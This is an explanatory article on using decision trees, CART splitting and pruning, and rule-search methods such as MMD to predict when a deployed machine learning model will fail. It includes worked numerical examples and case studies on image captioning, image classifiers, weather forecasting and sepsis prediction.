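# Decision trees and threshold rules for predicting when a deployed machine learning model will fail

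## Predicting a model's failures from its inputs

A machine learning model learns from examples to turn an input into an output, such as a camera image into "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", or a patient's test results into a diagnosis. Every such model still makes errors after it is deployed. Some seem random, but others recur in the same conditions, such as at night or in heavy rain, and someone who knew those conditions could tell in advance which outputs should be checked.

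One way to find the conditions is to learn them from the model's record of right and wrong answers. A decision tree is suitable because it sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no conditions that people can read, such as whether it is dark and whether rain exceeds 2 mm per hour. Here, the *deployed model* is the model in use, whose failures somebody wants to predict. A *failure* is a wrong output or, for numerical outputs, one that is wrong by more than a stated amount. The *failure predictor* is a separate model or rule that estimates whether the deployed model will fail on a given input.

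Predictable errors can be easier to manage than rarer, unpredictable ones. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) imagine two driving systems. System A detects every pedestrian by day but often fails at night. System B does better on average, but its errors follow no pattern. The researchers judge System A safer because a human can take over after dark. This holds only if someone does take over and the pattern is real. Intuition is a weak substitute for a learned predictor, at least with language models. The paper cites an experiment in which people trying to predict GPT-4's successes did barely better than guessing.

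### From a log to a failure predictor

As the deployed model answers cases, a log stores each case with its *features*, which are any recorded properties of the case. Someone later checks some of the answers and labels those cases correct or failed. A learning algorithm then builds a failure predictor by searching for feature values that separate the failed cases from the correct ones. When a new case arrives, the predictor uses its features to estimate the probability of failure before anyone knows the true answer.

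Researchers on AI evaluation call such a predictor an "assessor". *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes it as an external model that works from the features of each task, and notes that it can be any standard classifier, including a random forest (a method that combines the estimates of many decision trees). Such an assessor does not need to run the deployed model, so an operator can send a doubtful case to a person instead. *Beyond the high score* (2025) points out that an assessor can also estimate a score on a continuous scale, which makes the task regression rather than classification.

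Most of the practical difficulty is in labelling the training data, because many failures draw no complaint. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a language model to annotate 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The annotator tagged 63% of them as containing some failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Monitoring that relied on overt signs would have caught 12%. The exact percentages are uncertain because a model assigned the tags, and the chatbots were old. But when Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-turn prompts, failures were much rarer and the great majority still left no visible sign. Using complaints as labels would therefore mark most failures as successes, and a decision tree trained on those labels would partly learn to predict which users complain.

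Failure labels contain some noise even when people check them carefully. In *Towards Accountable AI*, Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018) trained decision trees to predict when an image-captioning system would fail, using labels based on whether crowd workers found each caption satisfactory. On average, 84% of workers agreed with the majority verdict. Disagreement among the people who define failure limits how certain any failure predictor can be.

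If staff review only the answers that already looked suspicious, the failure rate in the log will be too high. Some studies don't use a live log. *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (2026), for example, takes its labelled failures from the training and validation images of a tumour-segmentation model, because experts have already annotated them. But a model often does better on images it trained on, and its remaining errors on them may not resemble the ones it makes in a clinic.

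### Reading a table of flagged cases

Suppose an operator has checked 1,000 outputs of a pedestrian detector, and a failure predictor flags every output produced in darkness with rain above 2 mm per hour. The numbers are invented.

| | Failed | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (rain above 2 mm per hour and dark) | 48 | 72 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 52 | 828 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

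The *base error rate* is the share of all outputs that are failures, here 100 of 1,000 (10%). *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are failures, here 48 of 120 (40%). *Recall* is the share of all failures that the predictor flags, here 48 of 100 (48%). Some papers, including *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), call recall "error coverage".

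A *rule* is one condition on a feature value, or several joined by "and", such as "rain above 2 mm per hour and dark". A tree contains multiple rules. It might first divide the cases into dark and light, then divide the dark ones by rainfall. Each end point is a *leaf*, which holds all the cases that satisfy the conditions on the path to it. This tree has three leaves, one of which is the flagged row of the table. When only one leaf is flagged, precision is that leaf's error rate.

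Whether 40% is good depends on the use. Most of the alarms are false, yet a flagged case is four times as likely to fail as the average case. A tree that labelled each leaf by majority vote would never flag anything, because correct answers outnumber failures by 72 to 48 even in this leaf. Failure predictors usually instead flag a case when its estimated failure probability is above an *alarm threshold*. Any threshold between the error rate of the next-worst leaf and 40% would flag this leaf alone.

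Another measure, *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The rule in the table gives only two scores, high for flagged cases and low for unflagged ones. A random failure has a 48% chance of being flagged and a random success has a 92% chance of being unflagged, so the failure scores higher in 0.48 × 0.92, or about 44%, of pairs. The two tie in about 52% of pairs, and adding half of that gives an AUROC of 0.70. Pacchiardi and colleagues use AUROC to compare predictors for models of different accuracy because its values for chance and perfect ranking don't depend on the share of failures. By contrast, a predictor that flags cases at random has a precision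 equal to the base error rate, which differs between such models.

### Error trees and imitation trees

Two different kinds of tree can be trained on the same log, and they are easy to confuse because both "explain the model". An imitation tree, often called a surrogate, is trained to reproduce the deployed model's output *h(x)* for an input *x*. An error tree is trained to predict whether *h(x)* differs from the true answer *y*.

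Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024), in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, describe a neural network that predicts diabetes from eight columns of patient data, including glucose, blood pressure, body mass index and age. It is right 77% of the time, but its output doesn't show which predictions are wrong. An imitation tree, trained to reproduce the network's predictions, might predict diabetes whenever glucose exceeds some level. Even a perfect imitation would repeat the network's wrong predictions without distinguishing them from the right ones. An error tree uses the same eight columns to predict whether the network is right or wrong, and might show that the wrong predictions cluster among young patients with high insulin.

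An imitation tree cannot contain information about where the model is wrong, because the true answers *y* are not used to train it. If the true answers in the log were changed while every input and output stayed the same, the error tree would change but the imitation tree would not. A doctor who reads an imitation tree may still spot a foolish condition in it, but would be relying on their own knowledge to recognize the error.

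Singla and colleagues build error trees for image classifiers, labelling each image by whether the classifier's output is correct. Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models*, which documents a debugging dashboard, describes an "error tree" that also uses input features to separate errors from successes as sharply as possible.

Ahmed and colleagues take an intermediate approach. Their method works backwards through the trained network, from a condition on its output to conditions on each input column, and then counts how many of those conditions a new case violates. They report a correlation of 0.88 between violations and incorrect predictions. The method derives the conditions from the network's weights, without a log of errors, but they needed true answers to show that violations were related to incorrect predictions.

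### Which features the predictor may use

A feature can be used to predict failures if its value is known when the deployed model gives its answer. Such features include input columns and sensor readings taken at the time, such as rainfall or light level. Descriptions of the task, such as a question's subject or how much specialist knowledge it requires, can also be used if they are available in time.

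Information about an input that is easy to get in a laboratory can be hard to get once the model is deployed. *Automatic Test Suite Generation for Key-Points Detection DNNs using Many-Objective Search* (2020) predicts the size of a vision model's errors from the roll, pitch and yaw of the head and the ID number of the 3D face model used to generate each synthetic test image. The simulator supplies all four values exactly, but a deployed system would have to estimate the head's angles, and real faces have no ID number.

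Signals from inside the deployed model can also be used to predict its failures. Nushi and colleagues compared features that crowd workers supplied, such as the objects present in a photograph, with features that the captioning system generated, such as the objects it detected and its confidence in them. With a separate tree for each topic, the system's own signals predicted failure slightly better, at 78 to 79% accuracy against 75 to 76%. With one tree for all topics, human judgements of the system's components did better, at 71% against 68%. The system's signals can help even when they are false. Its detector reported a cat in 20% of images when under 4% contained one, yet "cat" ranked among the most informative features, evidently because it marked images that the detector handled poorly.

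The deployed model's output is a borderline input for a failure predictor, because it is available only after the model has run. A predictor that issues its warnings after that point can use the output, but Pacchiardi and colleagues do not allow this in their benchmark, partly to avoid running the model on cases where it will predictably fail, and partly to keep persuasive wrong answers from misleading the predictor.

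The true answer cannot be a feature, because it isn't available when the model is in live use. The log of past cases does contain it, so a tree given both the model's output and the true answer could compare them and score 100% on those cases, yet be useless on new ones. This is an instance of *leakage*, which Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, in *Leakage in data mining*, define as introducing information about the target that should not legitimately be available. Leaving out the true answer is easy, but stand-ins for it are harder to spot. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe a study that predicted high blood pressure using, among its features, whether the patient took drugs for it. In a failure log, the equivalent would be a refund, a reviewer's note or a corrected record, all of which appear after the failure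 and because of it.

Some published rules need information that is unavailable while the model is running, which is acceptable if their purpose is debugging. Nushi and colleagues give the example of a captioning system that fails in 95% of cases when its object detector's precision is below 0.8 and fewer than five candidate captions satisfy people. Both conditions depend on human judgement of the image in question, so the rule could not raise an alarm in its current form. Singla and colleagues find that among images whose true label is "purse", the error rate rises from 31% to 42% when a feature that seems to respond to the buckle is weak. Applying that rule to a new image would require already knowing that it shows a purse. They also group images by the classifier's prediction, and rules from those groups can be used while the model is running.

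### Three questions about one rule

People quote the rule "rain above 2 mm per hour and dark" in answer to three different questions, but it is more useful for some than for others. A driver may want to know whether the detector will fail on the road ahead. An engineer deciding which images to collect wants to know where failures concentrate. The fleet's owner wants to know what would prevent them, such as better headlights or a different camera.

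Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, sort data analysis along these lines. Description summarises data, and it answers the engineer's question by showing that 48% of the failures fell in 12% of the cases. The driver needs prediction, which maps known features to unknown outcomes and requires the pattern to hold on cases outside the log. The owner wants *counterfactual prediction*, an estimate of what would have happened had the world been different.

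The driver and the engineer both need to compare groups of cases as they occurred. In the table, 40% of dark, rainy cases failed and about 6% of the rest did. The owner needs to compare the dark, rainy cases with those same cases on a lit road, which the table doesn't show. The 6% can't be used as the failure rate for the lit road, because the other cases differ in more than light. They may have had drier lenses, slower traffic or pedestrians in brighter clothes, and headlights would change none of that.

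More data of the same type does not turn a prediction into a causal estimate. Hernán and colleagues argue that once people have chosen and measured the inputs and outputs, an algorithm can learn to predict the outputs and measure its accuracy without further expert knowledge. A causal estimate also requires knowledge of how the system works, and no score computed from observational data can confirm that it is correct. In their example, an earlier hospital stay may help a model predict death from heart failure, but that does not mean keeping patients out of hospital would save lives. Random assignment is the best way to estimate a causal effect. The owner could fit new headlights to a random half of the cars and compare failure rates.

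Singla and colleagues present their rules as guidance for engineers, not as predictions, and say that the rules show how input characteristics correlate with failure. They suggest repairs, such as masking the buckle in training images of purses, but leave it to human experts to decide what type of failure each rule describes and how to mitigate it.

Two properties of ordinary logs are a large part of why the three answers differ. The first is *correlation between features*, which means that the value of one feature carries information about another, as when most of the rainy hours in a log are also dark. A tree often uses only one of two correlated features, so a feature's absence from a rule is poor evidence that it is unrelated to failure.

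*Confounding* occurs when some factor, the *confounder*, affects both the feature used in a rule and the chance of failure. The feature can then predict failure well even if changing it would not prevent any failures.

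## Growing a decision tree on a model's errors

The usual way to grow an error tree is *CART* (Classification and Regression Trees), a method that Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone published in 1984. CART starts with all the logged cases in one group and splits them in two using the condition that best separates failures from successes. It then splits each new group the same way.

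Suppose a model that identifies traffic signs in camera images has a log of 10,000 answers, of which 200 are failures, so its base error rate is 2%. The log also records how hard it was raining and whether it was dark.

### Choosing the first split

Each split uses a single feature. For a numerical feature such as rainfall, CART sorts the recorded values and tries a cut between each pair of neighbouring values, so 500 distinct values give 499 candidate cuts. A yes-or-no feature such as darkness gives one candidate cut.

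CART compares the candidates by measuring how mixed the resulting groups are, usually with *Gini impurity*. If a share *p* of the cases in a group are failures, the group's Gini impurity is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is the chance that two cases drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different outcomes. The impurity is 0 when all the outcomes are the same and highest, at 0.5, when half the cases are failures. For the whole log it is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392.

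The score of a split is the average impurity of its two groups, weighted by their size. A cut at 2 mm of rain per hour gives 1,000 rainy answers with 100 failures (impurity 0.18) and 9,000 drier answers with the other 100 (impurity 0.022). The weighted average is 0.1 × 0.18 + 0.9 × 0.022, or 0.0378. Here is how that compares with three other candidates:

| Candidate split | Failures if yes | Failures if no | Weighted impurity |
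|---|---|---|---|
| Rain above 0.5 mm per hour | 115 of 2,000 | 85 of 8,000 | 0.0385 |
| Rain above 2 mm per hour | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 9,000 | 0.0378 |
| Rain above 5 mm per hour | 40 of 300 | 160 of 9,700 | 0.0384 |
| Dark | 100 of 3,000 | 100 of 7,000 | 0.0390 |

CART picks the cut at 2 mm because that cut leaves the least impurity. Cutting at 5 mm would give a group with a higher failure rate (13%), but that group has only 300 answers. The drop in impurity from any split equals 2*w*₁*w*₂(*p*₁ − *p*₂)², where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the shares of cases in the two groups and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their failure rates. So a good split needs groups with different failure rates, and neither group can be tiny.

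When failures are rare, impurity is low before any split, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how useful a split is. Here, impurity falls only from 0.0392 to 0.0378, even though the failure rate is nine times as high in one group as in the other.

Some versions of the method replace Gini impurity with *entropy*, −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). The drop in entropy, called *information gain* or *mutual information*, is how much knowing a case's group reduces uncertainty about whether it failed. Smith, Holder and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting algorithmic bias in medical-AI models using conformal trees*, describe Gini impurity as requiring less computation than entropy.

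### Splitting again, stopping and pruning

CART now treats each group as a new log and searches all the features again. Among the 1,000 rainy answers, the best split is on darkness. The 200 dark answers contain 60 failures (30%) and the 800 light ones contain 40 (5%). The split lowers the impurity of the rainy group from 0.18 to 0.16. The rainy group is a tenth of the log, so the impurity of the whole tree falls by 0.002, to 0.0358. Darkness matters far less in the drier group, where 40 of 2,800 dark answers and 60 of 6,200 light ones are failures. Splitting there lowers the tree's impurity by less than 0.00001.

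Without a limit, CART would keep splitting until each leaf held only failures or only successes. Most of those leaves would describe individual cases in the log and be useless for predicting new ones. People therefore set limits, such as a maximum depth (the number of splits on the longest path) or a minimum number of cases per leaf.

Another limit is a minimum drop in impurity, but it can stop the tree too early. If each split had to lower impurity by at least 0.0015, CART would reject the rain split, which lowers it by only 0.0014, and would never reach the darkness split below it, which lowers it by 0.002.

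*Cost-complexity pruning* avoids this by growing a large tree first and cutting it back afterwards. It looks for the smaller tree *T* with the lowest value of

*R*(*T*) + α|*T*|

where *R*(*T*) is the tree's impurity, |*T*| is its number of leaves and α is a charge for each leaf. With α = 0.0015, the costs in the example are:

| Tree | Leaves | Impurity | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splits | 1 | 0.0392 | 0.0407 |
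| Rain only | 2 | 0.0378 | 0.0408 |
| Rain, then darkness if rainy | 3 | 0.0358 | 0.0403 |
| Rain, then darkness on both sides | 4 | 0.0358 | 0.0418 |

The three-leaf tree has the lowest penalized error, so pruning keeps the useful darkness split and removes the useless one. People generally choose α by *cross-validation*. They divide the log into, say, five parts, grow trees on four of them with different values of α, test those trees on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set.

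*R*(*T*) can also be the share of cases that the tree misclassifies, but pruning then works badly when failures are rare. Successes are the majority in every leaf of the four trees above, so if each leaf predicts its majority outcome, all four trees always predict success and misclassify the same 200 cases. Any penalty for leaves would then remove every split.

### Reading the rules off the paths

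To read a rule from a finished tree, follow a path from the top to a leaf and join its conditions with "and". If a path cuts rainfall twice in the same direction, say above 2 mm and then above 5 mm, the rule needs only the stricter condition. A path to rain above 2 mm but not above 5 mm needs both. The three-leaf tree gives these rules:

| Rule | Answers | Failures | Failure rate | Share of all failures |
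|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain above 2 mm per hour and dark | 200 | 60 | 30% | 30% |
| Rain above 2 mm per hour and light | 800 | 40 | 5% | 20% |
| Rain of 2 mm per hour or less | 9,000 | 100 | 1.1% | 50% |

Every answer satisfies exactly one rule. If each rule predicts the most common outcome among its answers, the tree is 98% accurate but never predicts a failure, even though answers in dark, rainy conditions are 15 times as likely to fail as the average answer. To get warnings, an operator has to set an alarm threshold below 30% or give failures more weight when growing the tree.

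The rules are also less definite than they look. CART might choose another cut if the log were slightly different, and when the main feature is missing, it can use a stored "surrogate" condition on a correlated feature instead.

The failure rates in the table come from the same cases that CART used to choose the splits. CART kept the best of hundreds of candidate splits, and a split can be best partly by luck, so the worst leaf usually looks worse than it is. A fairer estimate comes from counting the failures in each leaf again using *held-out* cases, which have labels but were not used to grow the tree.

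The tree's leaf rates can be inflated even if the deployed model was trained on none of the logged cases, because the tree itself was fitted to those cases.

### Errors measured as a quantity

A temperature forecast is rarely exactly right, so labeling forecasts as failures requires an error threshold. Han, Leeuwenburg and Murphy (2024), in *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning*, count a forecast as a "critical error" if it misses by more than 2 °C. A tree trained on that label would treat misses of 2.1 °C and 9 °C the same.

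CART can instead predict the size of the error, using *variance* in place of Gini impurity. For a group of *n* cases with errors *y*ᵢ and mean error *ȳ*, the variance is

(1/*n*) Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²

and the best split is the one that lowers the weighted average variance the most. Suppose a forecaster misses by 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1 °C in four calm hours and by 3 °C in each of two windy hours. The variance of all six errors is about 1.17. Splitting on wind leaves a variance of 0.0625 in the calm group and 0 in the windy one, for a weighted average of about 0.04. Each leaf then predicts its mean error, 0.75 °C when calm and 3 °C when windy.

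Variance and Gini impurity give the same splits when a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, because the variance of a group is then *p*(1 − *p*), half its Gini impurity.

The tree should normally be trained on absolute errors. With signed errors, forecasts that are 3 °C too warm and 3 °C too cold would average to zero in a leaf, and the tree would find conditions where the forecaster is biased in one direction instead of conditions where its errors are large. Splitting on variance also squares each deviation from the mean, so the position of a split can depend on a few very large errors. Splitting on absolute deviations from the mean reduces that effect.

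### Growing trees for images

Rainfall and darkness are easy to use as features because someone recorded them. Image collections often contain only pixels, and a rule about the brightness of one pixel would be meaningless to an engineer. Singla and colleagues' system, Barlow, takes its features from a second neural network. They chose one trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because people find the internal signals of such networks easier to interpret.

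No one names these signals in advance, so a person has to decide what each one responds to, such as a buckle. To help, Barlow shows the images that activate the signal most strongly, a heatmap of the relevant area, and versions of the images altered to strengthen the signal. In a test, 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft each looked at two groups of images. All 14 could describe the features for at least one group, and 10 could for both.

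Barlow studies one class of image at a time. It computes the mutual information between each signal and failure, keeps the 20 highest-scoring signals, and grows a tree with a depth of at most 3. The tree is kept small so that an engineer can keep its rules in mind, though a larger one might separate failures better.

Accuracy, precision and recall are little help in judging such a tree by majority vote, since a leaf with a 45% failure rate would count as predicting success. Barlow instead multiplies each leaf's error rate by its error coverage, the share of all failures that fall in it. Singla and colleagues use the product to rank leaves and call the sum over all leaves the *average leaf error rate*. For the sign reader it is

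0.30 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.011 × 0.50 = 0.106

against a base error rate of 0.02. In other words, if you pick failures at random and look up the error rate of the leaf each one is in, the average is 10.6%. At least one leaf must have an error rate that high, since an average can't exceed its largest value.

This measure is Gini impurity in another form. The definitions imply that a tree's weighted Gini impurity equals 2 × base error rate × (1 − average leaf error rate), which for the sign reader is 2 × 0.02 × 0.894, or 0.0358 as before. The base error rate is fixed for a given log, so the two measures rank trees identically. Further splits can never raise Gini impurity on the cases used to grow the tree, so they can never lower the average leaf error rate on those cases. Singla and colleagues report that trees of depth 3 score better than trees of depth 1, but that would be true even if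 the extra splits had only fitted noise.

The purse example uses a single split. The leaf for a weak buckle signal has an error rate of 42%, against 31% for all purses, and contains 64% of the failures. These figures imply that the leaf contains about 47% of the purse images and that the error rate among the rest is about 21%. The average leaf error rate is 34.3%, only slightly above the base error rate of 30.9%. In these images, the model therefore fails more often on purses with a weak buckle signal, but it still classifies most of them correctly.

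The trees grouped by prediction work the same way, and their rules can be applied to new images. When the classifier predicts "Rhodesian Ridgeback", a dog breed, it is wrong 21% of the time. This rises to 32% when the signal for a dog collar is weak.

Singla and colleagues checked whether each tree's top-ranked leaf had an error rate more than 10 percentage points above the base rate and contained over 20% of the failures. For a standard classifier and trees of depth 3, the leaf met both criteria for 90% of classes when they grouped images by true label and 65% when they grouped them by prediction. With trees of a single split, the figures were 60% and 21%.

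None of these error rates comes from held-out data, because the procedure grows the tree and counts failures in its leaves on the same images. The classifier had also trained on those images. Singla and colleagues chose ImageNet's training set because it has about 1,300 images per class, while the validation set has 50. Reusing the images is fine for rules whose stated purpose is "not to predict failure", since an engineer can look at the purses and judge whether the buckle matters. An operator who wanted to use 42% as an alarm probability would need to measure it again on new images.

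### One tree or one for each topic

Barlow's separate trees follow an approach that Nushi and colleagues had already tested on their image-captioning system. In that system, a detector lists words for what is in the image, a language model writes possible captions from those words, and a third component chooses the best caption. Pandora, their tool for analysing the system's failures, groups images by the objects in them into 30 topics, such as kitchens and snowboarding, then grows a tree for each topic, splitting by mutual information.

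The study used 1,000 random images from the validation set of MSCOCO, a public collection of captioned photographs. Crowd workers found 57.8% of the captions satisfactory, so failures were common, unlike in the sign example. The satisfactory share ranged from 45.5% for a group of images featuring men, phones and ties to 100% for vegetables.

A single tree for all 1,000 images was only 59.7% accurate when its features were the objects and activities that people said a caption should mention. Guessing "satisfactory" every time would have been 57.8% accurate. Separate trees for each topic, using the same kind of features, reached 75.6%.

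Part of that gain comes from the grouping rather than the trees. Every vegetable caption was satisfactory, so always guessing success would have matched the vegetable tree's 100% accuracy. The train tree was 77.5% accurate, against 77.4% for always guessing success. Other trees improved more on a constant guess. The snowboarding tree was 95% accurate, against 75% for always guessing success. For the men with phones and ties, a tree using people's judgements of the captioner's components was 84% accurate, against 54.5% for always guessing failure. But 1,000 images over 30 topics is about 33 per topic, so one or two images can noticeably change any of these figures.

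The tree for the kitchen group showed that captions often failed when someone in the image was standing. The researchers looked at those images and concluded that "standing" was too generic and that people preferred captions about cooking or preparing food. In the baseball group, captions were usually wrong when the detector reported a kite.

Nushi and colleagues measured accuracy with five-fold cross-validation within each topic, so they tested each image on a tree grown without it. They do not report a similar check for the counts of satisfactory and unsatisfactory captions in the leaves of their example trees. The results therefore support the claim that some topic trees predict failure, but they are weaker evidence for any particular rule, such as the one about kites.

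Pandora can also miss failures that don't follow its topics. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) calls it an effective way to find features that correlate with or predict failure, but notes that it depends on the clustering algorithm to form meaningful groups. Cabrera and colleagues prefer to collect written descriptions of failures from users. These can mention things nobody thought to record as a feature, but a developer has to read and sort them, which Pandora partly automates.

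### From past errors to next week's forecasts

A stricter test is to grow a tree on past errors and check whether the leaves with the largest errors still have large errors on later data. Han and colleagues did this at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. Their prototype models, which they tested on past data, correct regional forecasts of temperature and dew point (a measure of humidity) for 11 weather stations. They train each model on nine weeks of data and use it to forecast the following week, then move the window forward and train a new model.

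For each window, the researchers also grow an error tree on the model's errors over the nine training weeks. A leaf counts as high-error if it holds at least 1% of the cases and its *root-mean-square error* (the square root of the average squared error) is at least twice the overall figure. The system flags any same-day forecast from the following week that falls in such a leaf, using only information available when the forecast is made.

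In one published tree, for dew point at Archerfield Airport, one leaf covers cases within a narrow range of east-west wind and before a certain hour. The average absolute error in this leaf was 0.90 °C, compared with 0.67 °C over the full nine weeks. The leaf held 13.5% of the cases and 18% of the total error. These figures come from the data used to grow the tree. The rule is also hard to read because its cut points are in rescaled units, such as a wind range of −0.31 to −0.16.

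The results for the flagged forecasts do come from held-out weeks. The trees flagged 7.3% of forecasts on average, and the paper reports their root-mean-square error as "1.1-1.7 times greater than average" depending on the station. This probably means 1.1 to 1.7 times the average, since the paper later reports that all its warning methods combined found errors 1.1 to 1.5 times as high as average.

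On that reading, errors were higher than usual when the trees gave a warning, but by much less than the training data suggested. The selected leaves had at least double the usual error in the training data, but the following week every station's figure was below double. Some leaves probably looked bad by chance, and the weather may have changed. The forecasting model had also trained on those nine weeks, so its errors there may have had a different pattern from its errors on new data. The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

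Han and colleagues acknowledge both misses and false alarms. At Geraldton in January 2023, for example, the combined methods missed large temperature errors on the 31st and raised a false alarm on the 12th.

They also added two checks for failures that a tree is likely to miss. Each leaf needs a minimum number of cases, so a rare kind of failure may never get its own leaf. One check therefore finds the three most similar cases in the training data and flags the forecast if the model did badly on them. The other flags forecasts where the most important feature is outside its range in the training data. This happened at Archerfield on 30 March 2023, when the dew point suddenly fell and the model greatly overestimated it. A tree would put such a case in whichever leaf covered the lowest values in the log, even though the log contained nothing that extreme. These out-of-range cases made up only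 about 0.5% of the data, but at some stations their root-mean-square error was up to twice the average.

### Testing whether the worst leaf is really worse

Any decision tree with at least two leaves has a worst leaf, even if the deployed model's failures are random. Smith and colleagues tried to distinguish real weaknesses from chance in a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model makes hourly predictions for intensive care patients and aims to identify sepsis up to six hours before it begins.

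After exclusions, the study used records from 10,274 visits to Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta between 2016 and 2020, of which 1,770 (17%) involved sepsis. The researchers trained the model on patients admitted before 2019 and tested it on those admitted from 2019 onwards. For each test patient who had sepsis, they calculated the share of hourly predictions that were correct. They then grew a CART regression tree to predict this share from characteristics such as age, race, insurance and other illnesses, using cross-validation to choose settings such as the pruning penalty and a maximum depth of 3 or 4.

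To judge the leaves, Smith and colleagues adapt *conformal prediction*, a method that turns a single estimate into a range. In its standard form, a 90% range contains the true value for a new case at least 90% of the time, provided the new case comes from the same population as the earlier ones. They give each leaf a range based on how far its patients' accuracies are from the tree's estimate. They report a problem only if a leaf's whole range is below the ranges of all the other leaves, and they require a confidence level of at least 80%.

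At Grady, one leaf met the requirement, at a confidence level of 90%. It held patients who were on a ventilator, younger than 45 and living more than 3.35 miles from the hospital. No other leaf exceeded 70%. The researchers also applied the procedure to a sepsis model trained at Emory University Hospital, with 69,232 visits. Its worst leaf stood out only at the 40% level, so they reported no problem there. The Emory result neither contradicts the Grady result nor provides a second test of the Grady rule, because the model and patients were different.

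The sepsis model was not trained on the test patients, so its accuracy on them is a fair measure of its performance. But Smith and colleagues used these patients both to grow the tree and to calculate the range for each leaf. A conformal guarantee normally requires the ranges to be calculated on separate cases, because a tree fits the cases it was grown on better than new ones. The true confidence in the Grady leaf may therefore be below 90%.

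Their simulations are somewhat reassuring, because the procedure reported a weak spot in at most 1.6% of runs on artificial data that had none, for any sample size and number of features they tried. But the simulations used a majority vote of five trees, while the procedure described for real data repeats the search several times and reports a problem if any attempt finds one. This makes false findings more likely.

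It is also unclear what kind of errors the model makes on patients in the Grady leaf. Most hours in intensive care do not precede sepsis, so the model's accuracy on a patient depends mainly on whether it avoids false alarms. Across the test set, the model flagged 64% of the hours it should have, but only 0.4% of its flags were correct. Low accuracy for young, ventilated patients could therefore mean extra false alarms rather than missed sepsis, and those problems would call for different responses.

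The rule would be hard to use as a live warning because the tree was grown only on patients who had sepsis at some point, and a doctor doesn't yet know whether a new patient will develop it. Before using the rule, the hospital would have to check whether the model is also less accurate for young, ventilated patients from further away who never develop sepsis.

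## Searching directly for rules that isolate errors

A decision tree must assign every case to a leaf, including the thousands that need no rule, and its first split becomes part of every rule. The alternative is to search directly for conditions that pick out many failures and few successes, leaving the rest undescribed. Buchwinkler's *Explaining Mispredictions of Machine Learning Models with Influential Input Features* classifies this as *subgroup discovery*, the search for groups of cases in which some property, here failure, is unusually common.

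Suppose the log of the traffic sign reader also records whether the camera lens was dirty. It was dirty for 300 of the 10,000 answers, and 45 of those (15%) were failures. Rain above 2 mm per hour still gives the best first split, so CART has to split on the dirty lens separately in each branch. After splits on rain and then darkness, 270 of the 300 answers are in the dry branch, 24 are in the rainy, light one and 6 are in the rainy, dark one. If each leaf needed at least 50 cases, the tree could isolate only the dirty-lens answers in the dry branch. A direct search can report "lens dirty" as a single rule, even though it overlaps with "rain above 2 mm per hour and dark".

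### Building rules one condition at a time

Jürgen Cito and colleagues described a search of this kind, Machine Learning Model Diagnosis (MMD), in *Explaining Mispredictions of Machine Learning Models using Rule Induction* (2021). MMD needs only the features, the deployed model's answers and the true answers, so it works for any type of model.

Buchwinkler explains that MMD first labels each answer as correct or failed. It then lists single conditions, called *atomic predicates*. For a categorical feature, such as road type, the list includes two conditions per category, such as "is a motorway" and "is not a motorway". For a numerical feature, MMD places cut points that divide the cases into groups of equal size, and adds a condition for each side of each cut. CART, by contrast, tries every cut between neighbouring values.

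MMD then uses *beam search* to join conditions with "and", keeping a short list of promising rules instead of only the best one. At each step it adds a condition to a rule on the list, and the longer rule replaces the worst rule on the list if it scores higher. The score is a weighted sum of precision, recall and rule length, with the most weight on precision.

Keeping several rules helps because the best single condition may not be part of the best pair. In the sign reader's log, "lens dirty" has the highest precision of the single conditions discussed so far, at 15%, followed by rain above 5 mm per hour (13%) and rain above 2 mm per hour (10%). If a search ranked rules by precision and kept only "lens dirty", it would never test "rain above 2 mm per hour and dark", which has a precision of 30%. Keeping all three rules would let the search find that pair at the next step.

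One rule usually covers only some of the failures, so MMD sets aside the cases the first rule covers, searches the rest for a second rule, and joins the two with "or". It repeats this until the rules cover the share of failures the user asked for, although the penalty on length can make it stop sooner.

*Efficient Understanding of Machine Learning Model Mispredictions* (Eberlein, Cito and Grunske, 2025) recounts two uses of MMD at Facebook. One involved Bug2Commit, a model that matches bug reports to the code changes that caused them. MMD's rules showed that many of the model's errors occurred on long crash traces from iPhones and iPads. Engineers added features to the model, and its errors fell. In the other case, a model that recommended on-call staff was relying on an outdated feature, which added noise to its rankings. The rules helped engineers find and suppress the conditions where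 this happened. The summary does not give the size of the reduction in errors in either case, and the data are internal to the company, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

### Refitting small trees to the remaining errors

MMD can be slow, because each extra feature adds conditions to combine with all the others. With nine cut points per feature, each feature has 18 conditions, and 28 features give 122,472 pairs of conditions on different features. Beam search avoids testing every pair but still scores many rules. Eberlein and colleagues report that MMD can take up to an hour on a log of 50,000 cases with about 50 features.

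Their faster version, MMDFast, first trains a random forest to predict the deployed model's failures. It uses the forest only to rank the features by how much they reduce Gini impurity across the trees, then keeps the top three.

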